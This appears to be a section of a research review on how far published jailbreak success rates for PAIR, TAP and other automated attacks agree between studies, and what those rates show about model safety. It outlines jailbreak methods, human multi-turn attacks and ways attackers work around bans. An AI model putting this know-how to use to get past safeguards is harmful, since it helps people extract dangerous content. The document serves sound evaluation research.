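PAIR and TAP are common baselines for new attacks, so several teams have published success rates for them. These rates rarely come from the same experiment. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed ten earlier papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different test set-ups. The papers that introduced PAIR and TAP used the same set-up, so comparing rates for these two attacks is a good test of how well results agree between studies.

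### PAIR and TAP in six studies

The table below lists rates from papers already discussed and from a newer project, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). *Jailbreak Foundry* used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, including PAIR and TAP, and tested each under the settings of its original paper. All the target models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates do not describe current models. The last column compares each row with the baseline, which is the TAP paper's main test of GPT-4.

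| Study | Target | Requests | Attacker model | Judge | Query cap | PAIR | TAP | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues, 2023 version | GPT-4 | 50 AdvBench | Vicuna | GPT-4 | 60 | 62% | – | None stated |
| Chao and colleagues, 2024 version | GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 100 JailbreakBench | Mixtral | Llama Guard | 90 | 48% | – | Several |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 50 AdvBench | Vicuna | GPT-4 | PAIR 60, TAP 340 | 60% | 90% | Baseline |
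| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 123 new | Vicuna | GPT-4 | PAIR 60, TAP 340 | 60% | 89% | Requests only |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 50 AdvBench | Vicuna | GPT-4, then people | PAIR 60, TAP 340 | 60% | 74% | Final judge only |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 50 AdvBench | Vicuna | GPT-4 | PAIR 60, TAP 340 | 44% | 84% | Target and its system prompt |
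| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50 AdvBench | Vicuna | GPT-4 | PAIR 60, TAP 340 | 78% | 94% | Target and its system prompt |
| Akbar-Tajari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 AdvBench | Vicuna | GPT-4 | As in baseline | 60% | 90% | Apparently copied |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | HarmBench text requests | Set by each method | HarmBench classifier | Set by each method | 9.3% | 9.3% | Several |
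| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | 200 HarmBench | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama Guard 4 | 100 | 78.5% | 85.0% | Several |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | AdvBench | As in PAIR paper | GPT-4 | As in PAIR paper | 64% | – | None stated |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | AdvBench | As in TAP paper | GPT-4 | As in TAP paper | – | 86% | Rerun of the TAP paper's GPT-4o test |

Only two rows, the one with new requests and the one with human labels, differ from the baseline in a single condition. The new requests hardly changed either rate, but they were variants of the AdvBench requests. With human labels, PAIR stayed at 60% and TAP fell from 90% to 74%. Mehrotra and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o a different system prompt from GPT-4's, so those rows differ from the baseline in more than the target. Both models had the same system prompt, so the difference between PAIR's rates on them, 44% and 78%, does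 come from the change of target.

The row from Akbar-Tajari and colleagues adds no independent evidence, because they seem to have copied the figures from Mehrotra and colleagues' TAP paper. They may also have assigned one figure to the wrong model, since they list PAIR's 94% under the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, but Mehrotra and colleagues measured it on the 13-billion version.

Two studies can also report similar rates from different tests. PAIR reached 78% against GPT-4o in the TAP paper by Mehrotra and colleagues, and 78.5% in tests by He and colleagues. The match is probably a coincidence, because He and colleagues used different requests, a different attacker model, a different judge and a higher query cap, and ran PAIR as one long chain. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled their GPT-4o results by hand, PAIR's rate fell to 62%. TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4o was 16 points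 in the TAP paper and 6.5 in the tests by He and colleagues.

### How closely PAIR's rates repeat

The 2023 version of the PAIR paper and the TAP paper's rerun of PAIR are nearly the same experiment. Both teams used the same 50 requests, with Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. In the 2023 PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues ran 20 streams of three cycles, which set a limit of 60 calls. In the TAP paper, Mehrotra and colleagues say they kept PAIR's settings, and their averages also suggest a 60-call limit.

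| Target | PAIR paper, 2023 | Rerun in the TAP paper |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 94% |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 56% |
| Llama-2 7B | 10% | 0% |

The rates differ by seven points on average, which is three or four requests out of 50. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise mainly because the attacker model writes its prompts partly at random and because the target or the judge may have changed over time. A change in the target is plausible for commercial models, which companies update. Vicuna and Llama-2 have fixed, downloadable parameters, so only the judge could have changed for those two.

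The papers also differ on some settings. Chao and colleagues list a system prompt for Llama-2 that tells it to avoid harmful content, while Mehrotra and colleagues list none and say that this matches PAIR's public code. Leaving out such a prompt should make Llama-2 easier to jailbreak, yet Mehrotra and colleagues report a 0% success rate for PAIR, compared with 10% in Chao and colleagues' paper.

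Another setting, top-p, limits the attacker model to the most probable next words. Chao and colleagues set it to 0.9. Mehrotra and colleagues report 0.1 in the TAP paper, at which a model almost always produces the most probable word. If they also ran PAIR at 0.1, its streams would begin with nearly identical prompts, which is the weakness they say they observed in PAIR. The 0.1 may be a misprint, or may apply only to TAP. If it's correct and applies to both methods, part of TAP's advantage comes from a setting that hurts PAIR more.

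### Changing one condition at a time

Mehrotra and colleagues also varied TAP's set-up, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The final labels came from GPT-4 in every row except the one with human labels.

| Condition changed | New setting | TAP's ASR | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | 22.5 |
| Requests | 123 new ones | 85% | 28.0 |
| Final judge | People | 76% | 22.5 |
| Scores during the search | Pass or fail instead of 1 to 10 | 86% | 23.4 |
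| Attacker model's instructions | No detailed examples | 82% | 35.0 |
| Judge during the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 4.4 |

Most of these changes moved the success rate by a few points, but using a weaker judge inside the search cut it by 80 points. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrongly accepted harmless answers, so most searches ended within a few calls. Panfilov and colleagues saw no such effect, probably because their final classifier scored every answer.

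Such effects aren't stable enough to take from one study and use to adjust the rates in another. They differed even between two versions of one paper. In 2023, Chao and colleagues removed parts of PAIR's instructions in tests against PaLM-2. The ASR fell from 72% to 70% without the examples, and to 56% without the step in which the attacker model assesses its last attempt. In the 2024 tests against Vicuna, removing the examples lowered the ASR by 17 points, while removing the assessment lowered it by six. The later tests used a different target, attacker model, judge and list of requests, and any of these could have caused the reversal.

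The effect of a better attacker model varies just as much. When Akbar-Tajari and colleagues replaced Vicuna with Mixtral in their graph search, the ASR against Llama-2 rose by 42 points, but the ASR against GPT-4 fell by four.

### Explaining one gap: 48% against 60%

The 2024 version of the PAIR paper reports an ASR of 48% for PAIR against GPT-4, while the TAP paper reports 60%. The explanation in the TAP paper doesn't address this gap, because it compares the paper's results with the 2023 version of the PAIR paper, which reports 62%. The evaluations that produced the 48% and 60% figures differ in five conditions.

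| Condition | PAIR paper, 2024 (48%) | TAP paper (60%) | Likely effect on the 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 | Lowers it |
| Judge | Llama Guard | GPT-4 | Lowers it |
| Attacker model | Mixtral | Vicuna | Raises it |
| Query cap | 90 | 60 | Raises it |
| Requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | 50 from AdvBench | Unknown |

The first difference is the target model. Chao and colleagues call theirs GPT-4, but they used GPT-4-0125-preview, which belongs to the later GPT-4 Turbo series. In the TAP paper, PAIR also did worse against GPT-4 Turbo, with a success rate of 44% compared with 60% against GPT-4.

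Llama Guard probably lowered the rate as well, since it was the stricter judge in the comparison by Chao and colleagues. The attacker model probably raised it, since Mixtral did ten points better than Vicuna as an attacker when the target was Vicuna, though the paper has no such comparison for GPT-4. A cap of 90 calls instead of 60 gives PAIR ten more streams, which can only add successes. The effect of the requests is unclear, because neither team ran PAIR on both lists with everything else held constant.

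The published data don't show how much each difference contributed. If the target alone accounts for 16 points, as GPT-4's verdicts in the TAP paper suggest, the other four differences together raised PAIR's rate by four points. But by human labels, PAIR succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo and 60% against GPT-4, a gap of two points, which would mean the other four differences lowered the rate by ten. So even the direction of their combined effect is uncertain, and this calculation assumes that the effects are additive.

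Chance could also explain the whole gap. If the underlying rates were equal, the results of tests with 100 and 50 requests would differ by at least 12 points about one time in six.

Five conditions with two settings each allow 32 combinations, and the two papers cover two of them. A team could isolate the judge's effect on the final verdicts with fairly little work by having both judges score the same stored answers. Measuring the judge's effect on the search's direction and stopping point would require new runs.

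### Thirty attacks under their own settings

*Jailbreak Foundry* tests whether published success rates can be reproduced under the same settings. One AI agent reads a paper and writes a plan, a second turns the plan into code, and a third checks the code line by line against the plan. Fang and colleagues then run the rebuilt attack to try to reproduce one representative result from the paper, using the same target, requests, attack settings and, where possible, judge. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

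Across the 30 attacks, the new attack success rate was on average 0.26 percentage points above the published one. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, and their average absolute size was 5.7 points. PAIR's rate rose from 62% to 64% against GPT-4, while TAP's fell from 94% to 86% against GPT-4o.

Three of the printed differences don't match the rates beside them. Recalculating all 30 from the rates gives the same mean of +0.26 points, but an average absolute difference of 5.9 points. Chance probably explains part of these differences. The published rates average 84%, and two tests with that success rate on separate samples of 50 requests would differ by almost six points on average. Tests that reuse the same requests should differ by less, so chance may not fully explain the differences.

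The near-zero mean looks better than it should because Fang and colleagues gave an attack a second repair pass only if its rate was more than ten points below the published figure. They kept the new version only if it scored at least as high as the first. Six attacks qualified for the second pass, and their mean gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. That improvement raised the mean over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, so without the second pass the overall mean would have been around −1.5.

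Four attacks had success rates more than ten percentage points above their published rates, and none was rechecked. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest excess, 20 points, partly to stronger retries in the new code. If the rebuilt attack retries more than the original did, the two rates don't measure quite the same attack.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code. The versions built from the paper alone scored about 20 points lower on average, and 48.6 points lower for one complicated conversational attack. The gap was smaller across all 30 attacks, where the 22 with public code averaged 2.0 points above their published rates and the eight without it averaged 4.5 points below. Papers evidently leave out details that affect the ASR, such as default settings and the format the attack expects for its output.

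These results are good evidence that most of the published rates can be reproduced fairly well, but they cover only one result per paper. People originally judged the results of three of the attacks, but Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge.

### Reproducible rates that are still not comparable

A rate is reproducible if another team gets about the same number under the same settings. Two rates are comparable if the difference between them reflects what a reader wants to compare, such as the attack or the target. PAIR's result against GPT-4 on AdvBench is reproducible, since three teams found 62%, 60% and 64%. That doesn't make it comparable with the 48% in the 2024 version of the PAIR paper. The two rates would differ for several reasons even if each could be reproduced exactly. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, they estimate different quantities.

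The distinction also affects comparisons between attacks. Against GPT-4, the published rates are 62.0% for PAIR and 58.9% for ReNeLLM, which embeds a rewritten request in another task, so PAIR appears slightly stronger. When Fang and colleagues reran each attack under its own paper's settings, ReNeLLM scored higher, at 72.4% to PAIR's 64.0%. He and colleagues tested both attacks with 100 target calls and the same judge, and ReNeLLM averaged 98.7% and PAIR 60.8%.

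To compare attacks directly, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 on ten targets, using AdvBench requests and the same judge, GPT-4o. The average success rate ranged from 78.8% against GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9.1% against gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model. Half of the attacks never succeeded against gpt-oss-120b, but one that hides the request in a multi-step puzzle succeeded 82% of the time. Against GPT-5.1, released in 2025, the attacks averaged 29.5%, with individual rates between 0% and 94%.

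Even when a study runs several attacks under a common test, its results can't be carried over to another study's common test. TAP scored 0% against GPT-5.1 in *Jailbreak Foundry*, whereas He and colleagues measured 50% against GPT-5 with only 20 target calls. The newer version may be much harder to jailbreak, but the teams also used different attacker settings and scoring rules. ReNeLLM reached 97.0% against gpt-oss-120b in the tests by He and colleagues, but it isn't one of the two attacks that Fang and colleagues single out as having broken this model.

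### What standard benchmarks fix

| | HarmBench | *Jailbreak Foundry*, common test | *Fair ASR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Final judge | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Attacker model | Set by each method | Each attack's default | Same for all |
| Query cap | Set by each method | Each attack's default | Same for all |

HarmBench also fixes the length of the target's answers and has the target always choose the most probable next word. These rules remove several accidental differences, but they apply only after an attack has produced its prompts. HarmBench can therefore list an attack that searches with hundreds of calls and a strong attacker model beside one that sends a single prompt. The common test in *Jailbreak Foundry* has the same limitation, because each attack keeps the settings of its original paper. He and colleagues criticize standard benchmarks in general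 for this, and their own protocol fixes the number of target calls.

Studies that use the same final judge can still use different judges to guide the search. In the TAP paper, changing the search judge lowered TAP's success rate from 84% to 4%, although GPT-4 gave the final verdict both times. A benchmark could reproduce this gap with its official classifier, and readers couldn't tell from the scores whether the attack or its search judge was weak.

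Using the same settings for every attack can also favour some attacks over others. He and colleagues gave every attack the same small attacker model, which is fair as a test of the search method but may understate attacks designed for a stronger one. They ran PAIR as a single long chain, although Chao and colleagues recommend many short ones. A study should therefore report whether it also ran each attack with its recommended settings.

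### Rankings of attacks and of targets

TAP usually beats PAIR, but the margin varies between studies. TAP led by 30 points against GPT-4 in the TAP paper and by an average of four points across HarmBench's 29 text models. He et al. gave each attack 100 calls and found TAP ahead on four of five targets, with PAIR ahead by 30.5% to 22.5% on the fifth, gpt-oss-120b. Rankings are less stable between attacks with less similar designs. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, attacks that learn from the target's answers succeeded more often than attacks that sample many candidate prompts against GPT-4 (71.5% to 45.0%), but less often against GPT-5.1 (26.8% to 50.9%).

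Large differences between targets are more consistent across studies. In four sets of tests, PAIR's ASR was 10%, 4%, 0% and 9.3% against Llama-2, and 100%, 88%, 94% and, in HarmBench, about 50% against Vicuna. Vicuna was far easier to jailbreak in all four, although its ASR varied widely. The much newer gpt-oss-120b had the lowest average ASR in *Jailbreak Foundry*, and in tests by He and colleagues it had a lower ASR than GPT-4o under nine of eleven attacks. Its ASR was higher under the other two, by a single request in one case and by 16.5 points under Best-of-N.

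HarmBench, which tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, supports this pattern. Success rates were similar within a family of models but very different between families, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to training data and methods. Every attack did poorly against at least one target, and every target was weak against at least one attack.

The choice of attacks can change which target ranks as most robust. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against the character-string attack. Averaged over three versions of that attack, it had the lowest ASR, a quarter of that of the runner-up, Llama 2 13B. Averaged over all attacks, it ranked third, behind two Llama 2 models.

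When an attack has similar success rates against two models, their order is unreliable. In the 2023 version of the PAIR paper, PAIR's success rate was 62% against GPT-4 and 60% against GPT-3.5. In the 2024 version, it was 48% against GPT-4 and 51% against GPT-3.5. In the TAP paper's test of PAIR, the rate was higher against GPT-4 (60% to 56%) when GPT-4 judged the answers, but higher against GPT-3.5 (68% to 60%) when humans labeled the same answers.

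## What the rate says about a model's vulnerability

Even an accurate attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release, because that also depends on attacks nobody tried and on what people could do with the answers.

### What one success proves

One confirmed harmful answer proves that a failure exists. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose the question is whether a model can produce a certain kind of harmful answer at all. If the checks would let a false finding through with probability ε, a confirmed answer favours the hypothesis that it can by a factor of 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%. Finding no such answer barely changes the odds, because a model that fails very rarely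 would probably pass the same test.

One harmful answer proves that a model can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model fails. If 520 prompts produce one harmful answer, that result is about seven times more likely at a failure rate of 0.5% than at 1%, where about five harmful answers would be expected. A single success can therefore be evidence that failures are uncommon.

Stopping at the first refusal can also miss failures that repeating the same request would reveal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 7B answered 50 unmodified AdvBench requests once each, and none of three judging methods counted any answer as a success. With 100 answers per request, a StrongREJECT-style judge counted 50% of the requests as successes, and phrase matching counted all of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so a person would have to read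 those counted as successes to confirm that the model had failed.

### Cheap searches and version tracking

Automated search finds candidates for such proofs cheaply. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a dozen jailbreaks could be run on 313 requests, and the answers scored, in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. A person then has to read only the answers the judge accepted. False positives waste some of that person's time but don't distort the conclusion.

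A developer can also use a search to track successive versions of one model. Keeping the attacker model, judge, requests and call limit fixed removes most of the differences that make rates from separate studies hard to compare. The attacker and judge should be stored copies, because a company may update a hosted model between two tests.

Strong attacks make differences between model versions easier to detect. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. By the same calculation, about 44 requests per version are enough if a search succeeds on 50% of them against the old version and 25% against the new one.

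A falling rate shows better resistance to that particular search, but other attacks may still work as well as before.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that fails on every request still puts a limit on its own success rate. If the true rate is p, all n searches fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that probability is 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

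| Requests, none successful | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

The 3.0% limit for 100 requests is slightly lower than the 3.7% given earlier for PAIR against Claude 2 because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, while the 3.7% came from a two-sided interval.

The n in the formula counts independent trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. PAIR collected up to 9,000 answers from Claude 2, but they came from 100 searches, so n is at most 100. Duplicate requests lower n further. If AdvBench's 520 instructions were versions of only 58 behaviours, and the versions of each behaviour always succeeded or failed together, the upper limit after a run with no successes would be 5% instead of 0.57%.

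In JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded on 0 of 100 requests against Llama-2, which gives an upper limit of 3% on its success rate. That limit applies only to the same attack, with the same settings, on similar requests. A different attack succeeded on 90 of the same 100 requests.

### How far a clean result should change the odds

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's opinion of a model. Suppose the model either has a worrying harm rate p or an acceptable rate r·p, where r is less than 1. After n independent prompts without a harmful answer, the odds that the model has the worrying rate are multiplied by

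Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − r·p)]^n.

With p = 1% and r = 0.5, a hundred clean prompts multiply the odds that the model has the worrying rate by 0.60, so even odds become a 38% chance. After 520 clean prompts, the factor is 0.07. But if the worrying rate is 0.1%, the factor after 520 clean prompts is 0.77, so they hardly lower the odds. The table shows how many clean prompts are needed under Kaur's formula when r = 0.5.

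| Worrying harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Which column applies depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and O₀ is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, the factor must be no larger than 1/(L · O₀). A regulator who starts from even odds and sets L at 100 needs a factor of at most 1/100, so the last column applies.

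Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The conclusion about common harms depends on r, the acceptable model's failure rate. If that model never failed, 520 clean prompts would cut the odds of a 1% harm rate by a factor of 186 instead of 14. The choice of r makes little difference for rare harms, because even with r at zero, the same result would only multiply the odds of a 0.1% harm rate by 0.59.

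To infer safety in use, Kaur requires a large sample, test prompts that represent real use, and a result that carries over to prompts outside the test. When Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries, the average similarity between benchmark prompts and queries was about 0.06, against 0.18 among the benchmark prompts themselves. The benchmarks therefore don't resemble ordinary use, which is unsurprising for lists of harmful requests. Kaur acknowledges that they might still resemble real attacks, but knows of no large public collection of attack prompts to check this against. The result may also fail to carry over, because a model that refuses a familiar wording may comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language.

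The same reasoning applies to PAIR and TAP if each whole search counts as one trial. Let q₁ be the chance that the search succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. One failed search multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the factor is 1/9. If q₀ is 85% instead, the factor is only 2/3, because the search usually succeeds against both kinds of model and a failure is mostly luck. An ASR measured on unsafe models gives only q₁, so it would be 90% in both cases.

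To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the weakness in question. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Vicuna is a crude positive control for PAIR. The attack's 88% success rate against it shows that PAIR works on a model with few safeguards, but not that it would find a narrow flaw in a well-trained one.

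### People against automated attacks

The best-known evidence that a low automated rate can mislead comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI developers. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers attack four defences built on Llama 3 8B in 2024. The testers used 240 requests from HarmBench, excluding the copyright ones. Two of the defences, RR and Cygnet, interfere with the model's internal activity when it becomes harmful. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun to answer.

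| Defence | People | PAIR | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 29.6% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The two zeros for Cygnet come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human rate. The comparison is cleaner for LAT, against which three of the six automated attacks never succeeded. That puts the upper limit on each attack's success rate at 1.2%, while people succeeded on three quarters of the same requests.

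Several conditions differed between the people and the programs:

- **Conversation.** People could talk to the target over as many turns as they liked, and 92% of their successes took more than one. All six automated attacks used a single turn.
- **Time.** Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and as many as three testers could try the same one. The automated attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings.
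- **Temperature.** People could choose among three settings.
- **Access.** Two of the automated attacks could read the model's parameters, which people couldn't.
- **Checking.** A human success had to pass a human reviewer and then GPT-4o. For automated attacks, GPT-4o came first and people reviewed what it accepted.

Lenient checking doesn't explain the gap between the human and automated success rates. GPT-4o rejected 11% of the successes against LAT that human reviewers had approved, so without that final check the human rate would have been about 85%. For the automated attacks, people confirmed only 464 of the 630 answers that GPT-4o had flagged.

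The study can't show how much of the gap comes from human skill and how much from using multiple turns. Testing an automated multi-turn attack or limiting people to a single turn would help separate the two. Li and colleagues left out one such attack, Crescendo, because its code was not yet public, and they suggest the single-turn limit as future work. They also warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison, since human testing costs orders of magnitude more and the results could differ at equal cost.

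Automated rates were also a poor guide to which defence would better resist human attackers. Cygnet looked more robust than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often than they broke RR.

Automated attacks have improved since then. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A low success rate for PAIR or TAP therefore doesn't show that a model would resist other automated attacks or human attackers.

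### Answers that comply but don't help

A high rate can overstate a model's vulnerability if the harmful-looking answers are useless. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies treat safety as the refusal of harmful requests. On that view, any compliance is a failure, even if the answer is nonsense.

Souly and colleagues began with an attack that only translated the request into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

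They then measured how much different judges overrate such answers. Five people scored each of 1,361 answers, produced with 17 jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and they took the median. On average, phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than people did, PAIR's judge instructions scored them 0.15 higher, and HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric each scored them 0.01 higher. These averages describe models from 2024 and earlier, and an average error near zero can result from mistakes that cancel out.

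Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing. To separate the two effects, they ran two tests in which willingness couldn't change. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model that already complies with such requests. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

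This correlation across jailbreaks has exceptions. PAIR was one of the two most effective methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, as scored with the StrongREJECT rubric. Choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request gave average scores of 0.95 to 0.99 on the three models. Choosing this way also favours answers that the judge overrated, but the result suggests that someone willing to try all 37 could have obtained detailed answers to most requests.

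### The jailbreak tax

Even experts find it hard to check whether harmful instructions would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems, using either the system prompt or extra training. Then they jailbroke the models and counted correct answers.

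Claude 3.5 Haiku's parameters couldn't be changed, so the experiment relied on the model's existing safeguards. GPT-4o reworded the mathematics problems to mention bombs, drugs and similar subjects while keeping the numbers, and Claude refused 93% of the reworded problems. A second rewording, about unicorns and magic potions, served as a baseline for how much strange wording alone hurts performance.

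The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it was taught to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy after the jailbreak, counting only questions on which the attack got past the refusal. A weak attack therefore doesn't appear to reduce accuracy more just because the model still refuses some questions.

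PAIR had the largest tax. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school problems, and PAIR's tax of 91% implies that it solved only about 8% of those it answered after the jailbreak. On the hardest competition problems, the model lost more than 80% of its accuracy under PAIR and more than 40% under TAP. Both attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the time, and jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. A plain instruction that cancelled the system prompt's ban did not lower Llama's accuracy, so the loss came from the attacks, not the refusal training.

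Part of PAIR's tax may arise because its attacker model rewrites the request, and dropping or altering a number in a mathematics problem changes the answer. To guard against this, Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version of PAIR that could change only the text around the question. TAP had the same restriction throughout and still lost accuracy. Rewriting a harmful request might similarly lead the target to answer a vaguer or milder question than the original.

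The jailbreak tax (JTax) can reverse a ranking of attacks by success rate (ASR). Suppose attack A gets past refusals on 90% of questions with a tax of 90%, and attack B on 40% with a tax of 5%. Multiplying the ASR by 1 − JTax gives the share of the model's original correct answers that each attack recovers, which is 9% for A and 38% for B. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between ASR and tax, so the ASR can't be used in place of this product.

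How much it matters that a model loses accuracy when jailbroken depends on the request. A threatening letter doesn't have to be correct, so lost accuracy barely reduces its harm. Technical instructions do have to be correct, and a user who lacks the expertise to write them may also be unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Whether stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters to test whether more capable models cope better with confusing prompts. The larger models did not have a lower tax.

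A newer study from Anthropic, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests otherwise. It tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology questions. For each combination of jailbreak and question set, the team tried ten ways of asking and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the models, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

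The two studies used different kinds of attack, which may explain the disagreement. Nineteen of Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Better decoding wouldn't help with a question that an attacker model has changed. None of the 28 uses an attacker model, so the study doesn't show how much PAIR or TAP would reduce a current model's performance.

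Averaged over the models, the jailbreaks still reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks to make it less useful. The study covers one company's models and substitutes harmless questions for harmful ones, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the filters that Anthropic runs on its services. However, one strong attack that reduces accuracy only slightly is enough to support the conclusion, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking appears to be one.

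### From a laboratory rate to a live service

Laboratory tests normally let a search fail without consequences. On a live service, failed prompts can trigger rate limits, which slow the search, or cost the attacker an account. Suppose each prompt has an independent 3% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of ending in a ban. In a laboratory, 90 prompts succeed at least once 94% of the time. With bans, the chance of success before the account closes is

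0.03 / (1 − 0.97 × 0.90) = 24%.

An attacker who can open ten accounts gets back to a success rate of about 93%. The protection therefore depends on how well the provider can link accounts to one person, which an attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure.

Bans also do little against a jailbreak that has already been found. An attacker can search on a model they run themselves and send the service only the prompt that worked. The prompt may not transfer to the service's model, but trying it takes one call. A universal jailbreak is even more useful to the attacker, because the prompt from a single search can work for many requests.

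The risk depends on how people access a service as well as on outside filters. Cygnet's public chat page ended a conversation once its safeguard detected harmful content, but its API let users continue. Li and colleagues counted only jailbreaks that succeeded before this cutoff, which gave a success rate of 70.4%. Including later ones would have raised the rate to 77.5%.

Other differences make a laboratory rate too low. Li and colleagues note that a real attacker usually wants help with a few goals, not 240, and can spend more time or recruit more people. The number of attacks a provider sees may also be a poor guide to how many exist. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that strong jailbreaks lose value with use, so attackers have a reason to hold them back.

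None of these outer defences protects a model that people can download, and users can even remove its safety training by changing its parameters.

### What developers and public institutes report

Developers often leave out the details needed to interpret their robustness figures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated.

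Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why the unit of counting matters. It reports that the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic drew five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The rate per answer would be closer to what users experience, but nobody can calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

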